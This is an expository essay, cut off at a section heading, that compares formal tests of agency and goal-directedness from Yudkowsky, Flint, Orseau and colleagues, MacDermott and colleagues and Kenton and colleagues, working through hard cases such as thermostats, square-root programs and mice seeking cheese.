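# Thermostats, bottle caps, rivers, evolution and markets: cases on which tests of agency disagree

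## The question, and two tests that look at outcomes

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists commonly use the word "agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal. People and animals are the usual examples, and stones and planets the usual counterexamples. Over the past two decades, several researchers have tried to replace intuition with a formal test. Such a test is a definition, often with a formula, that takes a description of a system and returns a verdict or a score. The tests give the same result for many systems but different results for others, the best known of which is the thermostat.

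A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats a system as an agent when talk of its beliefs and desires helps to predict what it does. By that standard the thermostat just gets in: he describes it, as Orseau, McGill and Legg report in *Agents and Devices* (2018), as the simplest artifact that can sustain such a reading. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reach the opposite verdict. They ask whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Rewire the heater so that it cools the room, and an installed thermostat carries on exactly as before, so on their account it is not an agent. (The thermostat taken together with the designers who would have built it differently is one.)

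Later work has not settled the matter. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says the thermostat falls below a minimum standard for agenthood because it uses its setting only to compare it with the temperature. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) agrees that it falls short, partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) calls it "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the question has no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference, which includes where the thermostat ends and what counts as a meaningful goal.

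Theorists study such cases because easy ones don't put a definition to the test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) opens with a mouse that turns left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. Any definition worth publishing will classify that mouse as an agent and a rock as a non-agent, since whoever wrote it had mice and rocks in mind. A thermostat, a bottle cap, a river, natural selection and a market are harder to classify because each has some marks of an agent and lacks others, so a definition has to give some marks more weight than others. There is no agreed answer for the thermostat, so a surprising verdict does not refute a test, but it does reveal the choice in the test's design that led to that verdict.

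Five tests are defined exactly enough to apply by hand. Three look at behaviour, the way a system's outputs depend on its inputs. The other two, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Flint, look at outcomes and use the following terms. A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. An outcome is the state a system ends in, or the feature of that state that matters. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a utility function also assigns numbers that specify how much better one outcome is than another. Improbability is measured in bits. An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 is 1 bit, 1/4 is 2 bits, and 1/1,024 is 10 bits.

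### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, starts from a kind of prediction. Someone who knows what a powerful mind wants may be unable to foresee a single one of its moves and can still foresee that the world will end up high in that mind's ranking. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turns this into a number. Take the outcome x that occurred, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and convert the fraction into bits:

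OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The best scores 10 bits. The fourth best scores 8, because four of the 1,024 outcomes, or 1 in 256, are at least that good. An outcome halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. Yudkowsky remarks that a person would have to reshuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

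Where outcomes form a continuum there is nothing to count, and a probability measure has to stand in for the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several versions of the idea, recommends using one in every case. It calls this the default distribution: the probabilities of the various outcomes if nobody acts, or if everybody takes some standard action. The formula becomes

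OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

and 10 bits now means that things would have turned out this well by default one time in 1,024.

The ranking and the default distribution both come from outside the system. If we reverse the ranking, the best of the 1,024 outcomes becomes the worst, and its score drops from 10 bits to zero although nothing in the world has changed. Someone could also flip a coin thirty times, claim that a hidden mind wanted the exact sequence that came up, and rank that sequence above all others. The coin would then score 30 bits of optimisation power. *Defining optimization* lists this among the hard cases for any definition, because whatever happens, someone can claim that exactly that outcome was the goal.

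Yudkowsky's answer borrows from a formal version of Occam's razor. We should suppose that a mind with particular wants and a particular strength is at work only if doing so shortens the whole description of what we observe. An arbitrary string of thirty coin flips takes about 30 bits to spell out, whether as the result or as what a mind wanted, so supposing a mind doesn't shorten the description. He adds that there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to that description.

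These conditions depend on what an observer can work out, a drawback he acknowledges. A sufficiently powerful observer could model a human brain as moving parts and would not need to treat the person as an optimiser. A test that combines optimisation power with these conditions can therefore give two observers of different ability different verdicts on the same person.

The default distribution causes more trouble. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a single switch whose position decides whether the world survives. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, forcing it into the good one counts as 1 bit. If we change the example so that the switch would have been in the good position 99% of the time anyway, the same action with the same result counts as only about 0.015 bits.

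A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the same point with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and concludes that finding the right default is "the entire problem". That seems right, and the problem is serious for detecting agents. To build the default, one has to remove the system and leave everything else unchanged, which requires deciding where the system's boundary lies before measuring anything. The measure can therefore check a suspected agent, but it is poorly suited to finding one.

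The measure depends on how surprising an outcome would be if no optimiser were present, which a programmer can compute even when they know where an algorithm will land. This answers another objection, from a commenter who worries that such a programmer would feel no surprise, so that on this measure the algorithm would stop optimising as soon as someone understood it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raises a more fundamental objection to his claim that improbably good outcomes are strong evidence for an optimiser. In the commenter's example, any optimiser in the neighbourhood would achieve at least 100 bits, but the observed outcome is worth only 10. An outcome at least that good has a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising by default, yet observing it is evidence against an optimiser, which would have done far better. The evidence depends on how probable this exact outcome is with an optimiser and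 without one. The formula gives only the probability of an outcome at least this good without an optimiser, which is the familiar problem with p-values.

Critics have also complained that the score doesn't account for effort. Suppose one button brings about the best of all possible worlds and another delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores are very far apart. Yudkowsky accepted this when a reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a range. He was measuring how small a target somebody hit, not how hard the search was, since what is hard for one searcher is trivial for another.

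### Four repairs and what they cost

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first considers replacing a bare count with a default distribution, the least contentious of its changes. Because an outcome may be a matter of luck, the post then defines the optimisation power of an action as the average of OP(x) over the outcomes it might lead to. In the illustration with 1,024 outcomes, a coin toss between the best and the worst scores 5 bits on average, the same as an action certain to lead to the 32nd best.

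However, an action that leaves all 1,024 outcomes equally likely still gets an average score of about 1.44 bits, because even a random draw usually beats some of the alternatives. A small positive score therefore does not show that anything has optimised.

A third version tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. According to the post, second place out of three should count for more when it is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so it should leave the measure unchanged too. An earlier attempt by Alex Altair, which used the rate of change of utility, failed this requirement. The third version therefore subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then takes the fraction of the resulting default expected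 utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. The optimisation power is minus the logarithm of that fraction.

The post rejects the result because it depends on the worst outcome, even one that cannot happen. In an invented example, four equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best accounts for half of the total and scores 1 bit. If a catastrophe with utility −1,000 and probability zero is added, the four real outcomes are worth 1,000 to 1,003 measured from the new bottom. The best then accounts for about a quarter of the total, and its score doubles to about 2 bits. The post says the score falls towards zero, but by its own wording of the fraction, the score moves back towards the one that ignores utilities. The complaint about sensitivity holds either way. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to any of the sums,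 so the fraction for second place out of three is always 1 and the score is zero bits, however close its utility is to that of first place.

The last candidate comes from John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximising expected utility then amounts to choosing actions whose outcomes have short descriptions in a code built for that distribution, where the description of x takes −u(x) bits plus a constant. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why this is not a natural measure of optimisation in bits, though it looks like one. The number of bits by which one action beats another is the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing anyone's preferences.

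Yudkowsky's version, which uses only a ranking, is therefore better than it first appeared. Another commenter under the post thinks there is a reason for this. A process can optimise with only a ranking of outcomes, but an agent also needs a utility function because it has to choose between gambles. If outcomes are ranked from A (worst) to E (best), for example, the ranking alone does not determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. On this view, a large score for optimisation power does not establish whether a process is an agent.

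The terminology is not settled either. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page of definitions from a research group that works on the foundations of agency, defines "optimization power" as bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. It also says that researchers have no single agreed definition of optimisation.

### Flint's optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation without the ranking or the default distribution. He considers a closed physical system that contains both the optimiser and the thing it works on. This is an optimising system if it tends towards a target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards the same target set when it is disturbed along the way.

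His opening illustration is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. On each pass, it calculates the slope of that quantity, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004, and over many passes it reaches 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates keep falling toward the square root of two. Given time to converge fully, the program prints the same answer it would have printed without the change. Few programs recover like this. A running web server would probably crash or return something wrong if someone overwrote one of its variables at random.

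Flint says the basin includes every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. By the arithmetic of his printed code, overwriting the estimate with −1 leads to the negative root. Overwriting it with 0 leaves it at 0, because the slope there is zero. Overwriting it with 100 sends it to about −3,899 and then farther out on every pass. These cases don't undermine his definition, since he says that every basin has an edge, but they show that the edge is easy to misjudge even in ten lines of code.

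Billiard balls fail the test. Left alone, the balls on a table come to rest in some arrangement. Move one of them a few inches while they are still rolling, and they come to rest in a different one, so there is no target set to which they return. A satellite fails in a calmer way. A nudge does not send it wildly off course, as it might a billiard ball, but it settles into a new orbit and shows no tendency to go back to the old one. (Later in the essay Flint offers a satellite in orbit as an example of a stable loop that does count as a target set. The two remarks do not fit together, and the earlier one is right: a loop of that sort would have to draw a displaced satellite back.)

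Mathematicians call a target set of this kind an attractor, and Flint acknowledges drawing on the idea. A reviewer in the comments on his essay points out that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system reaches the target from anywhere in the basin by definition, including wherever a push leaves it within the basin. The clause is still useful in practice, because an investigator can apply it by disturbing the system and seeing what happens.

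The definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but gives no threshold for how small, so it leaves some cases unsettled. Flint considers the universe as a whole, which drifts towards maximum disorder. He denies that it qualifies, because disordered states already make up nearly all the possible ones, but then allows that it might be an extremely weak optimising system.

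The size of the basin also depends on which variables the investigator lists. Suppose a machine resets ten binary switches to zero whenever it starts. Including the switches in the description multiplies the number of starting states by 1,024 and adds nothing to the target set, so the machine looks like a much stronger optimising system. Flint tries to prevent this by insisting on physical states. For the square-root program, these are the arrangements of the atoms in the computer, and the basin consists of those in which a working computer is running the code. This requirement rules out studying an inert fragment by itself, but it does not determine how finely to describe the atoms.

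Time also poses a difficulty, because any of these systems will run out of power and decay into a uniform gas if sealed in a chamber for long enough. The essay suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only about the system's tendency up to some fixed time. Both are reasonable, but they add to the choices the investigator has to make.

Because so many systems qualify, Flint adds three measures to distinguish them. One of these, robustness, is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large, without changing its tendency. A self-driving car can cope with being in a different place on the road, but not with arbitrary changes to the memory that holds its software.

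Duality is the degree to which one can separate an engine of optimisation from the object it optimises. A robot is easy to separate from a vase it moves. A tree also optimises, in that it grows towards its full size and will sprout a new trunk if somebody cuts the old one down, but one can't divide it into a part that does the growing and a part that gets grown. Its DNA isn't a separate engine, because DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damage to the copies in a few cells has little effect on the tree's growth.

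Of the three properties, retargetability is the most relevant to a theory of agency. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Altering a few memory cells will make the robot carry the vase somewhere else. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, one would have to edit the genetic code in all its cells at once. A ball rolling into a valley has no small part that one could alter to change its target. Flint thinks retargetability may point to something like an agent, because someone can steer the whole system by altering a small part of it.

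Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability can locate the agent, because a change at almost any point in a causal model of the system alters the distribution of outcomes. Their objection counts against using retargetability to pick out one part of a system, but less against using it to compare whole systems, since a change that merely spoils the outcome does not produce an equally reliable system with a new target.

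Flint says that his tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. He does not say what further condition an optimising system must meet to be an agent. A reviewer in the comments proposes learning, meaning that an agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer warns that without such a condition, bacteria that spread an infection and a planet that heats up uncontrollably fall into the same category as a scheming mind, although they need completely different remedies.

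### Improbability against return

The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards honestly and it comes out in perfect order. Only one arrangement in 52 factorial is that good, so Yudkowsky's formula assigns the result almost 226 bits of optimisation power if the default is an honest shuffle. Under Flint's definition, no optimisation has occurred, because the cards would stay scattered if someone dropped them on the floor. If a person picks up the cards and sorts them again each time they are scattered, the person and cards together are an optimising system, since they return to the same order after every disturbance. With the same default, Yudkowsky's formula still assigns that order almost 226 bits.

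The two tests can also disagree about the square-root program. It passes Flint's test whatever we assume would have happened otherwise, but its optimisation power depends entirely on that assumption. If the default is a random pattern in the 64-bit memory cell that holds the estimate, the correct answer counts as 64 bits of optimisation. If the default includes the running program, the correct answer would have appeared anyway and counts as zero bits.

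In exchange for this independence, Flint gives up identifying which part of a system is the optimiser. Yudkowsky's definition presupposes an agent whose ranking the outcome satisfies. Daniel Filan had objected that definitions of this sort include objects nobody would call optimisers, such as a bottle cap or a human liver. Flint replies that we should ask whether the whole system tends towards its target, because asking which part is the optimiser assumes a division that need not exist. He points out that when a planet circles a star, nobody can say which of the two is doing the orbiting.

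This is convincing for trees, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the thermostat, because the system that may well return to 20 degrees after someone opens a window is a furnished room with a boiler and a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues' main complaint is that the definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. Orseau and colleagues instead assume a clearly identified system that receives inputs and returns outputs, which lets them examine the thermostat apart from the room.

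## Three tests that look at behaviour

Once someone has drawn a boundary round a system, its behaviour can be described by its policy, the rule by which its outputs depend on its inputs. A mouse's policy might be to go towards the smell of cheese four times out of five. The other three tests apply to policies, and their designers all start from Dennett. Orseau and colleagues, and later MacDermott and colleagues, quantify his claim that an agent is whatever we can usefully predict from its goals. Kenton and colleagues build on his remark that agents are moved by reasons, and look for a policy that changes when the reasons change.

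### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook uses a rough version to predict what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but that prediction is unreliable if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium.

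The intentional stance ignores the design as well. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For people's desires, he starts with familiar ones such as survival, food and comfort. He also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that assumption where the facts require it.

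His thesis is that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. What the system has inside doesn't matter, or, as he puts it in his later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), "whatever its innards". He holds that whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, but that the only way to settle it is to try the strategy and see how well it predicts.

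The strategy works on too many things. Dennett describes clams as keeping their shells shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and some apple varieties as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, so lightning would count as an agent if a little predictive success were enough.

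An explanation by goals therefore has to do better than some alternative explanation. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition, under which an explanation by goals is worth having where it unites things that the mechanical explanation leaves separate. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, set off by many different sensations. A physiologist looking at the mechanisms would probably find nothing that these episodes share with one another but not with the rest of the animal's behaviour. An explanation by goals unites them because they are all ways of seeking food.

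Orseau and colleagues make a similar point with a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give the parabola directly. Their example at the other extreme is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well even without searching ahead, merely by reacting to the position on the board. A full description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes one line and predicts a good deal.

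### The agent-versus-device test

To turn this comparison into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues set direct rules against goals. A direct rule, which they call a device, gives probabilities for the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. A goal is a utility function, and it makes predictions only in combination with a policy that usually takes the best action for that utility function. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one and therefore averages over all of them, giving each a weight, with the weights in each group adding up to 1:

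M_d = sum over rules of (weight of the rule × probability it gives to the observed outputs)

M_g = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × probability its policy gives to the observed outputs)

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid of cells with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenter chooses. A rule can depend on the triangle's last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The calculation allows for noise and estimates the probabilities of moves separately for each context. The first time a context comes up, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all n times it has been in that context, the probability that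 it makes that move next time is (n + 1)/(n + 4).

There are four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the researchers compute the best moves from every cell and assume a policy that takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They average over every error rate ε from 0 to 1.

They report the results as negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower figure means a better prediction, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last column below is calculated from the difference between the two columns before it.

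| The triangle's path | Direct rules (nats) | Goals (nats) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.001% |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 99.99% |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.001% |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | above 99.99% |
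| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The result for the circle can be checked by hand. Suppose the triangle goes round a two-by-two block, so that only four contexts arise. Over 25 steps, one context comes up seven times and the others six times each. Six identical responses add ln 84, or 4.43 nats, and seven add ln 120, or 4.79, so the four contexts total 18.08. (The printed 18.01 is probably a slip, because the probability published with it matches 18.08.) Guessing blindly among four moves would give 25 × ln 4, or 34.66 nats. The four goals give 37.48, so they predict the circle worse than blind guessing does.

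Orseau and colleagues argue that it is less tempting to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls once someone states its rule, which is to turn right when there is a wall in front. (The probability printed for this run doesn't match the gap of 25.46 nats between its two figures, but both strongly favour the rule.) However, avoiding walls was not on the list of goals, so the calculation shows only that simple reactions predict this path better than a desire for one of four balloons.

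The path that switches balloons is harder to classify, because the result depends on whether the observer allows an agent's goal to change. If each goal has to last for the whole path, the goals score 92.14 nats and the rules 64.49 (lower is better), so the triangle counts as a device. The table's figure of 30.30 comes from a model that lets the goal change at any step, with a probability that shrinks over time. Under that model the same triangle counts as an agent.

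When the triangle moves at random, neither explanation predicts it well. Blind guessing over 100 steps has a loss of 138.63 nats, lower than that of either the rules or the goals. The test has no third option, so it returns a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. It also omits the design stance, which Orseau and colleagues set aside in a footnote. This matters for artefacts such as alarm clocks, since their intended function is often the best guide to what they will do.

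A goal can win even though some rule could always produce the same moves. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese on the left in ten trials and on the right in another ten, and goes to it every time. Under the rules, the response to each side has to be learned separately, so the record has a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1 in 121. A goal has a single error rate that covers both sides, so if the only goals on the list are getting the cheese and avoiding it, the record has a probability of 1 in 21 under the goals. P(agent) is then 121/142, or about 85%. This is a very small example of Bennett's unity condition, because one goal links responses that the rules have to treat as unrelated.

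#### The prior over rules

The observer gives each rule a weight before seeing any data. These weights are called the prior, and the verdict can depend on them. In the grid world, the prior covers only rules that react to the last move and the cell ahead. For a general test, Orseau and colleagues first consider Ray Solomonoff's prior, which covers every rule that a computer program can express and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Shorter rules start with an advantage, but this fades with enough data because the prior's penalty on the right rule is at most that rule's length in bits.

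This prior covers so many rules that it includes the agents, because a program that takes a goal and works out the best action is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. If the planning part takes c bits, then M_d can never fall below 2^−c times M_g, however long we observe. With an unrealistically short planner of 10 bits, P(agent) could never exceed 1,024/1,025. A real planner would be much longer and the ceiling much closer to 1, but there would still be a limit to how strong the evidence for agency could get.

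Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. Planning is slow, so a rule that imitates a planner gets a lower weight. But the test does not penalise the time spent planning towards a goal, so it now favours goals, and the researchers observe that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of, for example, 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. The factor of two is chosen by hand. The choice of prior would not matter where the evidence is strong, as with the circle, but it could decide the verdict for a system that rules and goals describe about equally well. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

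### The goal-directedness score

MacDermott and colleagues also measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they compare its predictions with chance and don't consider direct rules. A system's score is therefore no lower if a very simple rule also explains its behaviour. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a quantity rather than a probability, and there is no threshold at which a system becomes an agent.

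The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The mouse example has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The investigator picks one variable as the possible decision and another as the possible target, then assumes a utility function over the target, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

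A goal by itself doesn't imply a policy, since the mouse might be good or bad at getting what it wants. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, on the principle that one shouldn't assume more than one has to. When there is a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × expected utility of d in situation s) ÷ (the same expression summed over all actions)

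The number β measures competence. At zero the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably. The score takes whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln π_β(chosen action) − ln (1 ÷ number of actions) ]

where the average is over what the system actually does. If it makes several decisions, the terms add up.

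For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because π_β then also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Chance gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, π_β predicts it perfectly when β is infinite, so it scores 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69 nats.

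Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. Related methods fix β at 1, so the perfect mouse appears more goal-directed when the cheese is worth 2 than when it is worth 1. When β is fitted, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore avoids a fault that made one of the proposed repairs to optimisation power fail.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is at least zero, which a completely random policy gets, and at most the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. For ten decisions with two actions each, the maximum is 6.93 nats. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A longer task allows more evidence, so a high score on a long task and a low score on a short one are not directly comparable.

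They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, because all policies then do equally well and the most random of them is pure chance, which leaves nothing to gain.

#### High scores that mean little

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs towards it. This is because the formula allows β to be negative, and a very negative β perfectly predicts the behaviour of the mouse that runs away. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also mention a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, but they don't adopt it.

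The choice of target causes a bigger problem. If the target includes the system's own actions, then any deterministic policy, even that of a wheel that turns left, can get the maximum score, because there is a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us very little. They avoid the problem by choosing targets outside the system, such as the state of the maze. But a system may pursue something that nobody thought to include, and its score will then be misleadingly low.

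When the investigator has a target but no particular utility function in mind, the score is the highest that any utility function over that target achieves. If the system affects a distant target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for the intermediates as for the distant target. An investigator who wants to detect a plan for next week can therefore look at what that plan requires tomorrow.

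#### The cliff experiments

The published experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. A wind sometimes pushes the system one square upwards. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square, and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

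In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies with error rates ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 nats at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at 0.5, and to almost nothing beyond that. They also trained a small neural network to find whichever utility function over the squares gave the highest score. Scored this way, the same policies fell from 26.1 nats to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

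In the other experiment, they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and then four, and scored the best policy for each version. The scores for the actual reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. Apart from the small rise at the end, this fits their explanation that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, since many policies would succeed. The scores with the network's utility function stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 nats, because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicts it well.

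When the goal was a single square, the network's utility function scored 34.3 and the actual reward scored 37.8. A search for the best utility function should score at least as high as the actual reward, which is one of the candidates. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm can stop short of the best solution, so its result is only a lower bound.

For the actual reward, the score falls from 37.8 nats for a flawless policy to 2.4 for a policy with an error rate of 0.1. The likely reason is that the policy's mistakes differ from those the test models. A policy of the form π_β seldom makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward and often makes ones that lose little, whereas the policies in the experiment were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. The agent-versus-device test also measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, but it assumes that mistakes are equally likely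 everywhere, so it would probably penalise these policies far less.

#### Later criticism and a successor

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the score using variations on the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. In another a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that the definition is too permissive, because any behaviour then counts as optimal. But the formula gives every policy zero in both cases, provided that the mouse's route to the black hole doesn't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that, when the cheese is missing, zero is also the highest available score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they all score zero, which is the right result.

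Their objection about the fineness of goals is harder to meet. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The score can separate two goals only if they call for different actions in some situation in the model, and the model will always leave out finer distinctions. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that move at the same time, each observing the other's decision. The arrows then form a loop, which the causal models behind the score do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle the loop, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and that such scores measure the fit between a formal model and a system. This conclusion is less damaging than it sounds for a measure built on Dennett's idea, since he also tied belief to the success of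 a predictive strategy.

Another complaint comes from Tom Everitt, who had worked on both the score and the adaptation test. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures fail to separate trying from ability. Imagine one mouse with a poor nose that always follows it and so finds the cheese 80% of the time, and another with a perfect nose that bothers to follow it only often enough to get the same result. If the causal model includes the position of the cheese and not the smell, both score 0.19 nats. Everitt and colleagues propose instead

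GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance within the system's abilities − random performance)

By this formula the first mouse gets 0.3/0.3, or 1, and the second gets 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. (The older score can tell them apart as well if someone adds the smell to the model, since the first mouse then becomes perfectly predictable.)

The hard part is finding out what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues tested language models of early 2025 on tasks with toy blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower of two blocks when each measurement of a block's height is noisy. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task, simulated how well it would do the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared that with how well it actually did. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash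 came closest to using their skills fully. The method needs tasks that divide neatly into parts, so it would be harder to apply to a river. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) continue this line of work. Their paper, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, cites MacDermott's score, the agent-versus-device test, and Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism.

MacDermott and colleagues list two further limits of their score. Computing it requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of behaviour alone is not enough. The score also reflects only the situations the system meets, so two policies that differ in a single early move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the maze and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish a true goal from one that happens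 to fit the behaviour.

### The adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues use a series of experiments to test whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their main example is also a mouse. It stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

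An ordinary causal model of one trial contains the choice, the resulting position and the reward, with an arrow from each to the next. For each of these variables, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The position's mechanism is p, the reward's is q, and the choice's is the mouse's decision rule.

Changing a mechanism is different from changing what happens in one trial. The mouse has no chance to prepare if somebody picks it up once and puts it down on the left. But if somebody changes the ice permanently, the mouse can learn over many trials how its choices now turn out, and the investigator can look at the rule it settles on.

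The investigator changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and watches the decision rule. If q drops to 0.1, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. If q stays at 0.9 and p drops to 0.25, left is again better, because a mouse that chooses left will usually slip to the right. For each response, the investigator adds an arrow to the diagram from the mechanism that changed to the decision rule. The choice comes before the reward in a trial, but these arrows run the other way because the rule for choosing depends on how rewards come about.

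#### Finding the decisions and the goals

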